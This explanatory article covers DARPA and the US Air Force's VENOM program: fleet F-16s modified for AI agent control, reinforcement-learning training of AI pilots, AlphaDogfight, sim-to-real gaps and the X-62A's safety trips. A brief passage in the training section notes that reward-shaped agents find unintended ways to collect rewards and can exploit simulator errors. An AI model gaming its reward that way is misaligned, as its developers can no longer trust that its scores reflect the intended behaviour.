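# DARPA's VENOM program: from one AI research jet to modified fleet F-16s

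## What flew at Eglin in June and July 2026

VENOM, the Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model, is a joint program of the US Air Force and DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research. It modifies F-16 fighter jets from the ordinary fleet so that artificial intelligence (AI) software can fly them with a pilot in the cockpit. ("Viper" is what pilots call the F-16.) The program has six jets, all assigned to testing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. They began flying in June 2026. In July, one of them flew under the control of an AI agent for the first time. An AI agent is software that decides how to fly and sends its own commands to the aircraft.

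In June, test pilots flew the jets to check whether they still worked properly and safely after technicians had spent months adding hardware, software and recording instruments, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). The team did not let an AI agent take control in the air until July. Aerospace America, which interviewed the DARPA program manager, Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, gives the clearest account of that flight. A test pilot took off, handed control to the AI software on board, and later took control back to land.

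DARPA (2026) announced the flight on July 16, and the Air Force published its own release the same day. One of DARPA's photo captions places a VENOM jet in "autonomous systems testing" in June, which could suggest that an AI was already flying then, but the more specific Air Force release puts check flights in June and AI control in July. Its photographs show test pilot Ted Stevens (called Tim in the body of the release) before and after a flight on June 26, so the best-documented VENOM flight was probably one without AI control.

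Svan (2026) made a stronger claim in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, reporting that the AI operated the jet for most of the flight and attributing this to the Air Force and DARPA. Neither agency included that detail in its July 16 release. The claim may well be right, since an agent that takes over after takeoff and gives up control before landing could easily control the jet for most of a flight. But the handover described in Aerospace America would also be consistent with the AI controlling the jet for only five minutes of an hour-long flight.

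### Who runs the tests

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies, universities and military laboratories to work on ideas that are too uncertain for the armed services to buy outright. It has no laboratories or squadrons of its own. VENOM grew out of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, which tested AI agents in dogfights, the close-range turning fights between aircraft. Contractors working under ACE designed the VENOM Autonomy Kit, the added hardware and software that connects an agent to the jet. VENOM now serves another DARPA program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which will use the six aircraft to develop AI for long-range combat among several aircraft.

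In November 2022, DARPA invited proposals under AIR for AI agents that it would test first on F-16s, with a human supervising, and then move to drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022). It also wanted the program to produce a development process and the test equipment for it. The July flight, more than three and a half years after the call for proposals, used part of that equipment for the first time. AIR's main series of flights was still to come.

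Valpiani was due to leave DARPA at the end of July, and Lt. Col. Patrick Highland was taking over AIR. Terry Wilson, of the Air Force Research Laboratory's autonomous systems team, remained deputy program manager for both AIR and VENOM.

Two squadrons at Eglin share the Air Force's part of the work. The 40th Flight Test Squadron, part of the 96th Test Wing, does developmental testing, which checks that an aircraft works as designed and is safe. The 85th Test and Evaluation Squadron, part of the 53rd Wing, does operational testing, which checks that the aircraft would be useful to a combat unit. In many programs, operational testing starts only after developmental testing ends. When the first jets arrived in 2024, Brewer and King, in *F-16s arrive to be modified for autonomous testing*, quoted Lt. Col. Jeremy Castor, VENOM's lead for operational testing, as saying that basing both groups of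 pilots in one place lets them compare notes every day. According to the Air Force, the 40th has done most of the early work so far, which fits a program whose equipment is still being tested to see if it functions.

### Flying by wire, with a person on the loop

The F-16 is a convenient aircraft for software to fly because a computer already moves the control surfaces on its wings and tail. In older fighters, the pilot's stick moved these surfaces through rods, cables and hydraulic valves. The F-16, which entered service in the late 1970s, was the first mass-produced fighter to replace that mechanical link with electrical signals, a system called fly-by-wire. The pilot presses on a stick that hardly moves, sensors measure the pressure, and a flight-control computer works out which surfaces to move and how far. The F-16 needs the computer because its designers made the airframe slightly unstable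 so that it would turn quickly, and keeping it steady takes constant small corrections that no person could make fast enough.

An AI agent therefore doesn't need a robot arm to pull the stick. It can send electronic commands to the flight-control computer, which moves the control surfaces as it would for a pilot. But the pilot of an ordinary F-16 sets the throttle by hand, so the VENOM jets needed an auto-throttle, which sets engine power on command. The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) lists it among the physical changes to the aircraft.

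A testbed is an aircraft used to test something it carries, such as a new engine, a radar or, here, an AI agent. Engineers like to use a familiar type of aircraft. The Air Force has flown F-16s for more than four decades and knows how they behave, so if a VENOM jet does something odd, engineers can first check what they added to it.

The VENOM jets are also easy to confuse with the QF-16, a retired F-16 that the Air Force converted to fly with nobody on board, mostly as a target for missile tests. The VENOM jets always have a pilot in the cockpit. Lt. Col. Joe Gagnon, who commanded the 85th squadron when the first jets arrived, ruled out any flight without what he called "a human component".

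The military calls the pilot's role "human on the loop," meaning that the software acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This differs from "human in the loop," where the software proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. In other programs, the person on the loop is often at a console hundreds of miles away. A VENOM pilot is in the jet, can start and stop particular algorithms during the flight, and can return the jet to ordinary control with a switch.

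The pilot on board can intervene if something goes wrong, but also limits how the AI can fly the jet. A hard turn presses the pilot into the seat with several times the force of gravity, and a sudden, unexpected one can injure the pilot or knock them out. King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* reported in April 2025 that the engineers' main aim in one set of simulator tests was to confirm that no command from the AI could damage the aircraft or injure the pilot.

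Because a pilot was ready to take over during the July flight, a safe landing is weak evidence of how well the AI flew. Outsiders can't tell from the landing alone whether the AI flew faultlessly or the pilot had to intervene. The pilot knows, and the aircraft's instruments recorded what happened.

Pilots call combat "within visual range" when they can see each other, which for something as small as a fighter means a few miles. Close fighting is still largely visual and depends on a pilot's judgment, intuition and stereo vision, according to The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*. Beyond visual range, pilots have to rely on radar, other sensors and information sent by friendly aircraft over radio or data link, and they fire missiles at opponents they may never see. They know less, and an enemy has more ways to mislead them. DARPA's program page,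 *AIR*, sets the goal as combat at this longer range with several aircraft taking part. Neither agency has suggested that the July flight involved combat at any distance.

### From the first arrivals to the first flight

VENOM became public in 2023, when the Air Force asked Congress for nearly $50 million for it in the fiscal 2024 budget. The Air Force asked for just under $17 million for the following year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Three F-16s Arrive at Eglin, Ready to Be Modified*. Aerospace America found in budget documents that DARPA has separately put more than $132 million into AIR. The DARPA money covers AI agents and simulation as well as flying, so it is not the price of converting six jets.

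The first three of six planned F-16s landed at Eglin on April 1, 2024, and the last arrived on April 1, 2025. At that point, three of the jets were in a hangar being modified, and the AI agents had been flying combat in computer simulations since 2024.

King's report from that month also lists the remaining steps. Engineers would first check that the AI software could exchange information with the aircraft's systems. They would then use an F-16 flight simulator to confirm that no command from the AI could push the jet outside its flight envelope, the range of speed, altitude, angle and g-force within which it can fly safely. Ground tests with a fully modified F-16 would come next, followed by flight. This order makes sense because a fault that causes only a short delay in the simulator could destroy the aircraft and kill the pilot in flight.

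The ground tests took months. The team ran the engines and aircraft systems, checked that the kit and the recording instruments worked, did the maintenance checks, and confirmed that each modified jet was fit to fly. The agencies have not said when this phase began, which matters for judging whether the program ran late.

In April 2025 the Air Force hoped that a fully modified jet would be ready to begin testing "possibly within only 18 months" of the first arrivals. The Aviationist's *Last F-16 Set for VENOM Autonomous Aircraft Modification Arrives at Eglin* (2025) calculated that this meant October 2025, and Aerospace Testing International reported that a flight test program was planned for that month. The modified jets began to fly in June 2026, about 26 months after the first arrivals, and the first AI-controlled flight followed in the 27th or 28th month. By that schedule, VENOM was about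 eight months late.

The Air Force's original wording was looser, however. A jet that is "ready to begin testing" need not be ready to fly, and the next item on the program's list was ground testing. If ground tests began in January 2026, for example, and ran for five months, the slip against the original goal would be about three months, and the rest of the time would have gone to work that the 18 months never covered. Without the real start date, the delay is eight months against the goal as the trade press understood it, but it could be a good deal smaller against the goal as the Air Force wrote it. Neither agency gave a reason for the difference when it announced the flights.

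Either way, the delay is ordinary for a flight test program, and it shows how much work was involved. Engineers took more than two years to get from parked jets to a first flight, even though the F-16 is among the best-understood fighters in the world and they left its original flight-control and mission software unchanged. A second batch would presumably go faster, since the design now exists.

### What DARPA claimed

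The first sentence of DARPA's July announcement describes an F-16 "recently modified to serve as an autonomous flying testbed". The subheading above it is broader: "Historic VENOM milestone demonstrates scalable AI development capabilities for the operational fleet." A hurried reader could easily conclude from it that AI pilots are on their way into the Air Force's fighter squadrons.

Both descriptions have some basis. The VENOM jets came from the operational fleet, the aircraft that combat units train with and take to war, unlike the X-62A, the one-of-a-kind research jet that DARPA's earlier agents flew. They have the sensors and computers of an ordinary F-16, so an agent on a VENOM jet learns with the same equipment that a squadron pilot has. DARPA's claim that the flight shows an "ability to transform standard operational fleet aircraft" is fair if it means only that such a conversion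 is possible.

But so far, six jets have left ordinary service to become test aircraft, with special instruments on board and test pilots at the controls. Neither agency has announced that a combat squadron has received the kit or is due to receive it. The subheading doesn't contradict this, because it refers to "development". DARPA says it has demonstrated a way of developing AI for the fleet, which could be true even if no jet in ordinary service carries AI. One flight at one base could not have shown how far that method can scale, which depends on test capacity, cost and further conversions.

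The aircraft's name has shifted in a similar way. The Air Force's full title for the program is VENOM-AFT, for Autonomy Flying Testbed, meaning a flying testbed for autonomy. DARPA's text has "autonomous flying testbed", which describes the aircraft itself as autonomous. News reports have done the same. The Aviationist wrote in 2025 that the program would turn six F-16s into "autonomous aircraft", though further down it noted that pilots would always be on board. The Air Force's version is more accurate, because a VENOM jet's autonomy depends on the agent loaded into it, and the pilot can switch that agent off.

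Valpiani's own claims were more cautious than the subheading. He said the flights advanced "the infrastructure needed to develop" autonomous air combat, and added in the same announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it. That is a reasonable description of a program that has just got its test equipment working. His successor, Highland, spoke of "an early glimpse" of how AI agents might change air warfare.

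### What the agencies have not published

DARPA called the event historic, but the public record does not include the exact date of the first AI-controlled flight or the pilot's name. Stevens flew on June 26 and spoke for the test pilots in the Air Force release, but the Air Force did not say who was in the cockpit in July. The number of flights is also unclear. Both agencies referred to flight tests in the plural, but the Air Force may have been including the June check flights.

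The larger gaps concern what the AI did:

- How long the agent had control. Svan's "majority of the flight" is the only public indication, and it has no number of minutes attached.
- Which maneuvers it flew. Straight and level flight, gentle turns and hard combat turns would all count as AI control, and they would be very different achievements. Valpiani told Aerospace America that the agents must show they can handle basic flight operations before they move on to harder scenarios, beginning with dogfighting. That makes something simple the likeliest answer for July.
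- Whether the agent used the jet's radar or other sensors to make decisions. The kit gives it access to them, according to DARPA, but a first flight could have done without.
- What went wrong, if anything did. The agencies have released no count of the times a pilot took over unexpectedly, the software disconnected, or a safety limit stopped a command.

The fourth item matters most for judging the AI. A flight test program expects faults and exists partly to find them, so a list of failures would not be embarrassing. Program manager Michae Blaine of the 40th squadron said that the team finds ways to improve with each flight, which implies that there were things to improve. With a count of unplanned takeovers and the hours flown, an outsider could begin to estimate how reliable the agent is and, later, whether it is getting better. Without those figures, the July flight shows that the connection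 between the AI and the aircraft works in the air, but very little about how well the AI flies.

The maker of the agent is also unknown. DARPA declined to tell Aerospace America which contractors had developed the agents, and it named none of the companies behind the kit. Trimble's *EpiSci/PhysicsAI Named First Winner Of DARPA Air Autonomy Program* had already identified EpiSci and PhysicsAI as the first confirmed contractors on AIR, working together on software for long-range fights with several aircraft on each side. Their early contract doesn't show that their agent flew in July, because DARPA speaks of testing multiple agents and may not have flown them in the order it awarded contracts.

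Some of this silence has an obvious explanation, since an opponent would want to know which maneuvers an AI prefers in combat and what mistakes it makes. But an opponent would hardly care how many minutes it held control on a first flight.

No report of a further VENOM flight appears to have come out between August and early December 2026. The jets may still have been flying, since the agencies did not announce the June flights until mid-July. The published reports instead describe plans. Highland told the defense publisher Shephard that testing would move from single aircraft to several flying together (*AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*). In about September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights between AI-enabled systems as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. Such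 dogfights may be routine for AI in general, but neither agency has yet reported one involving the six jets at Eglin.

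## How AI pilots are trained in simulation

Developers train AI pilots in simulators because an untrained agent crashes many times before it flies well. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the software acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force has published the design of the agents now flying at Eglin. The best public account of the method comes from a Lockheed Martin team, which described in detail the agent that finished second in an earlier DARPA competition, the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020.

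### State, action and reward

An agent learns in a loop. At each step it receives the state, a list of numbers that describes the situation. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), the list covered the agent's own position, speed, acceleration, attitude (which way the aircraft points and banks), fuel and thrust, and the opponent's position, velocity and attitude. The agent responds with an action, in this case settings for the throttle and the three sets of control surfaces that roll, pitch and turn the aircraft. The simulator then calculates where both aircraft will be a fiftieth of a second later and returns a new state.

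The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In Lockheed's agent, this policy was a set of neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of values that training adjusts.

The training software keeps changes that increase the reward, which in the competition depended on damage. An aircraft did damage, without having to fire simulated bullets, whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree-wide cone extending from the attacker's nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500, so it added up much faster at close range. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

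The agent should not simply grab the largest immediate reward, since a good position now may be worth more in a few seconds. Reinforcement learning therefore aims for the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left( \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_t \right)$$

Here π is the policy, *rₜ* is the reward at step *t*, and *T* is the last step of the fight. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. 𝔼 is the average over all the ways the fight could go if the agent follows that policy. Lockheed's team set γ to 0.99 and added a bonus for unpredictability, which kept the agent trying new things.

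Apart from the damage formula, the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an agent makes one decision a second for three seconds, γ is 0.9, and the opponent is in the cone at 2,500 feet. If the agent holds that position, it earns 0.2 each second, and its return is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.542. Or it can give up the shot for a second to get closer, then hold the opponent at 2,000 feet and at 1,500 feet, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.846. The second plan is better if it always works. But if the opponent escapes half the time, and the agent then earns nothing, the expected return falls to 0.423 and the agent should hold its original position. The second plan is better only if it succeeds more than about 64% of the time. The agent isn't given the success rate, so it has to try both plans in many fights.

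If damage were the only reward, a new agent would learn very slowly. An aircraft flying at random almost never gets an opponent inside a two-degree cone, so nearly every fight ends with a score of zero, which gives the agent nothing to learn from. Discounting also slows learning, because at 50 decisions a second and a γ of 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 1% of its value.

Lockheed's team dealt with this by reward shaping, adding smaller rewards for things pilots consider useful, such as pointing the nose at the opponent or closing in from behind. It also added penalties for flying too low and for getting so close that the aircraft would overshoot. The team trained three policies with different mixtures of these rewards. One tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. The other two attacked from any direction, and one of them took more risks to get damaging close-range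 shots. Each policy took up to a month to train. A fourth network chose among the three ten times a second.

With shaping, an agent can find unintended ways to collect the extra rewards, and its developers' ideas about good flying limit what it can discover. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) preferred curriculum learning for their own agents, starting them on an easier task and making it harder as they improved. The team works at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which ran the competition for DARPA.

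### Practicing against earlier versions

An agent that trains against one opponent will probably learn that opponent's weaknesses and little else. Self-play gives it better practice. In APL's system, the newest agent fought a collection of its own earlier versions, and the software regularly checked its win rate. Once the agent reached a target rate, the software added a frozen copy of it to the collection, and training continued against the larger group. The system rated every version with Elo scores, as in chess, and usually picked the stronger ones as opponents. It kept some weaker ones in rotation so that the agent would not become too specialized.

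Lockheed's agent began with easy opponents that followed fixed scripts. Once it was winning more than half its fights, it also faced its own earlier versions and imitations of rival teams' agents, about 30 opponents in all. The software then adjusted the schedule after every match to avoid wasting time on opponents the agent already beat consistently.

According to The Decoder, Heron Systems, the small company that won the competition, trained more than 100 AI pilots with different goals and network designs. Its developers were inspired by AlphaStar, DeepMind's AI for the strategy game StarCraft II. Ben Bell, Heron's lead machine-learning engineer, called this group a "league", according to Tech Monitor.

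### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the trials to find out whether an AI agent could learn to dogfight at all before it spent more on ACE. It chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The teams all used the same simulator, which APL had built around JSBSim, an open-source program that models the physics of flight. The project began in September 2019, and the teams had less than a year. In trials that November and the following January, their agents fought opponents that APL had written, from one that flew straight and level to one trained by self-play.

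The final ran online from August 18 to 20, 2020. All eight agents fought APL's opponents on the first day and each other on the second. On the third, the best four played a knockout tournament with 20 fights in each match. Heron beat Aurora 17 kills to 2 and then Lockheed 16 to 4.

Heron's agent next fought a human pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, who flew a simulated F-16 with a virtual-reality headset. Neither side started with an advantage, and the only weapon was the nose cannon. The agent won all five fights, most of them with quick, accurate shots as the two aircraft first passed each other. In the last fight the pilot survived the early passes by maneuvering hard out of the plane of the turn, but still lost. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0, so the lopsided score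 did not depend on a technique unique to Heron.

Heron's developers credited their win to relying on reinforcement learning alone. A company representative told Janes that its agent had learned everything this way, from moving the controls to choosing tactics, while other contractors used expert systems, which follow rules written by people. Bell also credited the agent's slower control rate, Aviation Today (2020) reported. Heron's agent changed its controls about ten times a second, while most competitors seemed to do so about 50 times. The slower rate made its flying smoother, and because the agent couldn't keep correcting itself, it had to learn to line up shots that would stay on target for the next few seconds.

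### What perfect information was worth

Both teams' agents received the opponent's exact position and movement throughout the fight, without the errors that real sensors make. This made aiming much easier. To do damage, an agent had to point within one degree of its opponent, which at 2,000 feet means within about 35 feet, less than the length of an F-16. A modest error in the opponent's estimated position would have spoiled the shot. The agents could also use the opponent's exact velocity to predict where it was about to be, and they never lost track of an aircraft behind them.

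The organizers tried to make the contest fairer by having the pilot's headset show the distance to the opponent and how fast it was changing, and enlarge the image of the enemy aircraft. But the pilot still had to read a display, make a judgment and move a stick, while the agent could turn the same numbers directly into commands. DeMay and colleagues acknowledged that the top teams' wins over expert pilots involved "some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". Pope and colleagues left imperfect information for future work, so nobody outside the program can say how much of the 5–0 score was due to the agent's perfect information.

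Complete information also made the learning problem simpler, because an agent that has it can choose well from the current state alone. An agent that can lose track of its opponent has to remember what it last saw and estimate what has happened since. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* pointed out that awareness of the opponent will have to come from the sensors and processors on each aircraft by the time the Air Force fields its first uncrewed wingmen, planned for before 2030.

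### From one-on-one to two-on-two

After the trials, DARPA hired Boeing, EpiSci, Georgia Tech, Heron and PhysicsAI to extend their agents to two-against-one and two-against-two dogfights (DARPA, 2020). Under ACE, the agents would start in simulation, then move to small drones and finally to full-size aircraft. This progression led to the X-62A flights.

VENOM's own simulations began in 2024 and followed a similar order. By April 2025 they had gone from one-on-one to two-on-two fights, both within and beyond visual range, according to King. With two aircraft, each side must also decide which one attacks which opponent and who covers whom. The simulations run faster than real time, so an agent can fly many more fights in a day than a human pilot could.

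Maj. Trent McMullen of the 40th Flight Test Squadron said engineers can run one scenario 1,000 times, study how the agent's decisions vary, and recommend changes to its developers. Repeated runs help reveal rare mistakes. If an agent does something dangerous in one fight out of 200, the mistake most likely won't appear in a single run but should appear about five times in 1,000. If 1,000 runs produced no failures, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for the situations and opponents in the simulator. The Air Force has released no win rates or failure counts from this campaign.

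### AIR's two aims and its contractors

DARPA states two technical aims for AIR on its program page. The first is to create "fast and accurate models that capture uncertainty and automatically improve with more data". Each model simulates something an agent will deal with in combat, such as an aircraft, a radar or a missile.

Simulators need to be fast because agents train on so many fights. Even in AlphaDogfight, which had no radars or missiles, the simulator limited Lockheed's training, and a rented computer with 64 processors could run only 21 fights at a time. Simulators also need to represent uncertainty, because nobody has exact data beyond visual range. If a radar model always gives an enemy's true position, the agent will learn to trust its radar too much. A better model would also give the likely size of the error, so an agent could learn when to hold fire or look again.

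AIR's second aim is to develop algorithms for "real-time distributed autonomous tactical execution" in uncertain and changing conditions. "Distributed" means that each aircraft makes its own decisions, using its own sensors and whatever its partners can send, rather than having a single computer direct the whole formation. The aircraft's separate decisions must still combine into a sensible group tactic.

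In June 2024, DARPA confirmed six contractors for AIR's first phase, according to Aviation Week: Northrop Grumman Mission Systems, Lockheed Martin Missiles and Fire Control, BAE Systems, EpiSys Science (EpiSci), Systems & Technology Research, and Strategy Robot. Three of the eight AlphaDogfight teams went on to AIR, counting EpiSci's partner PhysicsAI, but the winner, Heron, is not among the six contractors.

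Lockheed Martin received $4.6 million, partly to make the government's existing models faster and better at predicting how real military systems perform (Lockheed Martin, 2024). Over 18 months, the company would use machine learning to simulate aircraft, sensors, electronic warfare systems and weapons, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Taps Lockheed Martin for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcement Program Support*. BAE Systems (2024) announced a $4 million award.

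DefenseScoop reported in 2022 that DARPA planned to spend $30 million on an 18-month first phase and $40 million on a 30-month second phase, with up to four contractors continuing. The public record shows only one that did, Systems & Technology Research of Woburn, Massachusetts. DARPA exercised an $11.4 million option with the company in August 2025, according to the contract database HigherGov. The original contract dates from February 2024, so the option came exactly when an 18-month first phase would have ended, and the sum is close to a quarter of the $40 million. Other contractors may well have continued without an announcement, and DARPA has not said whose agents are now flying.

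### Why a winning agent can fail in the air

Engineers call the move from simulation to a real aircraft "sim-to-real transfer" and call the difference between the two the "sim-to-real gap." *AirGym* (2025), which presents a training platform for drones, traces the gap to differences in how the aircraft moves, how its controller responds and what its cameras see. Reinforcement learning can make simulator errors worse because it searches for whatever scores best in the simulator, which can include a maneuver that works only because the simulator is wrong.

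The agent's commands may have different effects on a different aircraft. *BVR Sim* (2026) describes a simulated test of this. A policy trained only on an F-16 won about 53% of its fights on the F-16 and 80% on an F-22, as long as the control software that carried out its commands had the right settings for each aircraft. When the F-22 had the F-16's settings, the policy won none of 960 fights. A second policy, trained on five types of aircraft including the F-22, fell from 77% to 0.3% under the same change. So an agent with sound tactics can still lose every fight if the control software has the wrong settings for the aircraft. A real F-16 will match a simulated F-16 much more closely than an F-22 does, but not exactly.

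Controllers that transfer successfully from simulation to real flight still lose precision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) reports tests of several kinds of drone controller that were trained in simulation and then flown. All of them stayed stable and eventually settled on their targets, but their total tracking error rose by 35% to 60% on a measure that gives more weight to errors that last. That may be harmless for a drone that only has to hover in place. In a dogfight, the target keeps moving and the chance to shoot may last less than a second, so an aircraft that settles on the target slightly late may miss it.

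The hardest failures to diagnose involve the sensors. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports flights of a small aircraft trained in simulation to chase another. The interceptor had trouble keeping a moving target in its camera's view, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the learned controller or the tracking was at fault. When they replaced the target with a virtual one whose position the software supplied, the interceptor reached it and flew much as it had in simulation, which suggested that perception was the main problem. In earlier flights, the controller had also received data only 10 to 20 times a second, although it had been trained with data arriving 40 to 50 times a second.

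The same flights exposed a less obvious flaw in the training. Each episode had ended when the interceptor reached its target, so the policy never learned what to do next. In the air, it flew through the virtual target and then maneuvered aggressively to find it again.

By contrast, transfer from simulation to reality can be fairly easy when a machine has near-perfect information. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a pursuer and an evader trained against each other in simulation, and the pursuer's policy then flew a real quadcopter with no further training. But the evader was still simulated, and the quadcopter flew in a room eight meters square, where its position was measured 200 times a second by a motion-capture system that an F-16 over the Gulf would not have.

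Pope and colleagues found that their agent sometimes won a fight on one type of graphics processor and lost the identical fight on another. The networks' outputs differed by about one part in a million, perhaps because the chips rounded numbers differently, and the differences grew as the agent made 50 decisions a second. The team solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. Anyone moving an agent from a data center to a jet's computer would have to check for the same problem.

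Developers can narrow the gap through system identification, in which they measure the real aircraft and adjust the simulator to match. They can also use domain randomization, in which they vary the simulator so that the agent can't depend on one exact version of it. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, varied a drone's air resistance by up to 50% either way and its control delay between 4 and 36 milliseconds. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) combined both techniques with a curriculum, and its small drone performed flips without real-world retraining.

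These successes involved small drones that researchers can afford to crash and that were not fighting anyone. In combat, developers also have to guess how an opponent will behave. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) name imperfect situational awareness and complex flight physics as the main difficulties in simulating air combat with several aircraft. In a thesis on learned dogfighting, Greco (2026) found that agents became less stable as the simulation became more realistic. They were more sensitive to small changes in the reward, and their flight oscillated more. A more realistic simulator narrows the gap with real flight but makes learning harder, which is one reason that AIR seeks models that improve with data, some of which has to come from real flights.

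## What the X-62A research jet showed

DARPA first got such data from a fighter in December 2022, when AI agents from the ACE program flew the X-62A over Edwards Air Force Base in California. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers modified in the early 1990s to imitate other aircraft. For decades, test pilots had let untried control software fly it and taken over when something went wrong, so it was convenient for testing an AI agent. But it is unlike any F-16 in a combat squadron, so its flights provide limited evidence about the rest of the fleet.

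### A second flight-control system

The jet's older name is VISTA, for Variable-stability In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft. An in-flight simulator works like a ground simulator, but with real motion and a real view. Engineers program it to handle like another aircraft, often one that hasn't flown yet, so a pilot can learn what that aircraft would be like to fly. By 2001 VISTA had simulated the F-22, an Indian fighter and the X-38, an uncrewed NASA prototype, according to slides by Thurling and Landers (2001), *VISTA*. The Air Force Test Pilot School also teaches with it. Almost a thousand students and staff have practiced on it with "dangerously poor flying qualities," as the school's chief test pilot, William Gray, put it in Edwards Air Force Base's *X62A Vista*.

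VISTA can do this because it has a second flight-control system, which runs on separate computers alongside the F-16's own. The crew engages it once the jet is in the air. *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development* (1998), by Bailey and Landers of Calspan, the jet's operator, describes this added system as having nearly full authority over the engine's thrust and the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The person in the front seat flies through the added system, and the safety pilot in the back can take over at any time.

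The imitation works by calculation. For small movements, engineers can describe the real jet and the aircraft it is imitating with two equations:

$$\dot{x} = A x + B u \qquad\qquad \dot{x} = A_m x + B_m \delta$$

Here *x* is a list of quantities such as how fast the nose is rising, and *ẋ* is how quickly they are changing. *A* describes how the real jet moves by itself, *B* describes how strongly its control surfaces act on it, and *u* is the position of those surfaces. *Aₘ* and *Bₘ* describe the imitated aircraft in the same way, and *δ* is the position of that aircraft's controls. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives the positions that will make the real jet move as the other one would:

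$$u = B^{+}\left[(A_m - A)\,x + B_m \delta\right]$$

*B⁺* is the pseudo-inverse of *B*, which for a single control means dividing by *B*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* is −1 and *B* is 4 for the real jet, and that *Aₘ* is −2 and *Bₘ* is 2 for the other aircraft. If the nose is rising at 3 degrees per second and the pilot asks for 5 degrees of control movement, the computer moves the real surface by (−1 × 3 + 2 × 5) / 4 = 1.75 degrees. The pilot feels the slower, more heavily damped response of the other aircraft, although the real jet is livelier.

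Thurling and Landers describe a calculation of this kind for HiMAT, a NASA research drone that weighed about 3,200 pounds, a small fraction of VISTA's weight. They also note VISTA's limits. Its control surfaces take time to move, which adds a delay, and with the experimental system engaged the jet could pull no more than 6.8 g, compared with 9 g for an ordinary F-16.

In 2022 engineers finished an upgrade that adapted the jet for AI. According to I-Connect007's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power*, Calspan updated the simulation system, and Lockheed Martin supplied a Model Following Algorithm, which makes the jet behave like a chosen computer model, and the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS). SACS runs on a Lockheed Martin computer nicknamed the "Einstein Box" (50SKYSHADES's *VISTA X-62 advancing autonomy and changing the face of air power*).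 In October 2022, SACS integration was still due to be completed in November (Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022)), and AI agents were flying the jet on December 1.

Gregory Search, then an Air Force test pilot, wrote in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that ACE's agents commanded the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot would. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight-controls engineer for the jet, said in a DARPA video that agents send commands "as if they were sending commands into the simulated model" (The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*).

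When the agents flew the X-62A, it was imitating an F-16, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Software that makes the jet respond more like the simulated F-16 from the agents' training probably closes part of the gap between simulation and flight before an agent takes control. Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin has published how close the match was. If it was very close, the agents had an easier task than they would have on a jet without that software.

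### Safety trips

The X-62A's "safety trips" protect the jet automatically, even if the safety pilot does nothing. They monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot, The Air Current reported. Gray, who served as a safety pilot for ACE, said a trip can be disconcerting because "things still look like they're going bad initially". Engineers had proved the system in the late 1990s and deliberately left it unchanged in the 2022 upgrade.

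The trips let engineers change an agent quickly. Software that can crash an aircraft normally goes through long checks after every change. On VISTA, a fault in the experimental software should lead only to a handover, so Thurling and Landers described its computers as "NOT safety of flight critical" and said a change could be ready to fly in less than an hour. The same reasoning applied to the AI agents. An official from one of the programs told AFRL that the team could test an agent, update it with data from the flight and fly it again within hours, without raising questions about whether the aircraft was still safe to fly. Air Force Test Center's *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* gives 14 hours as the quickest turnaround.

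Gray said every one of these flights counted as "low risk," meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally, even though he described the software as "completely unproven." The low risk was mainly due to the safety trips, which would make a bad agent nearly as safe to test as a good one.

### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

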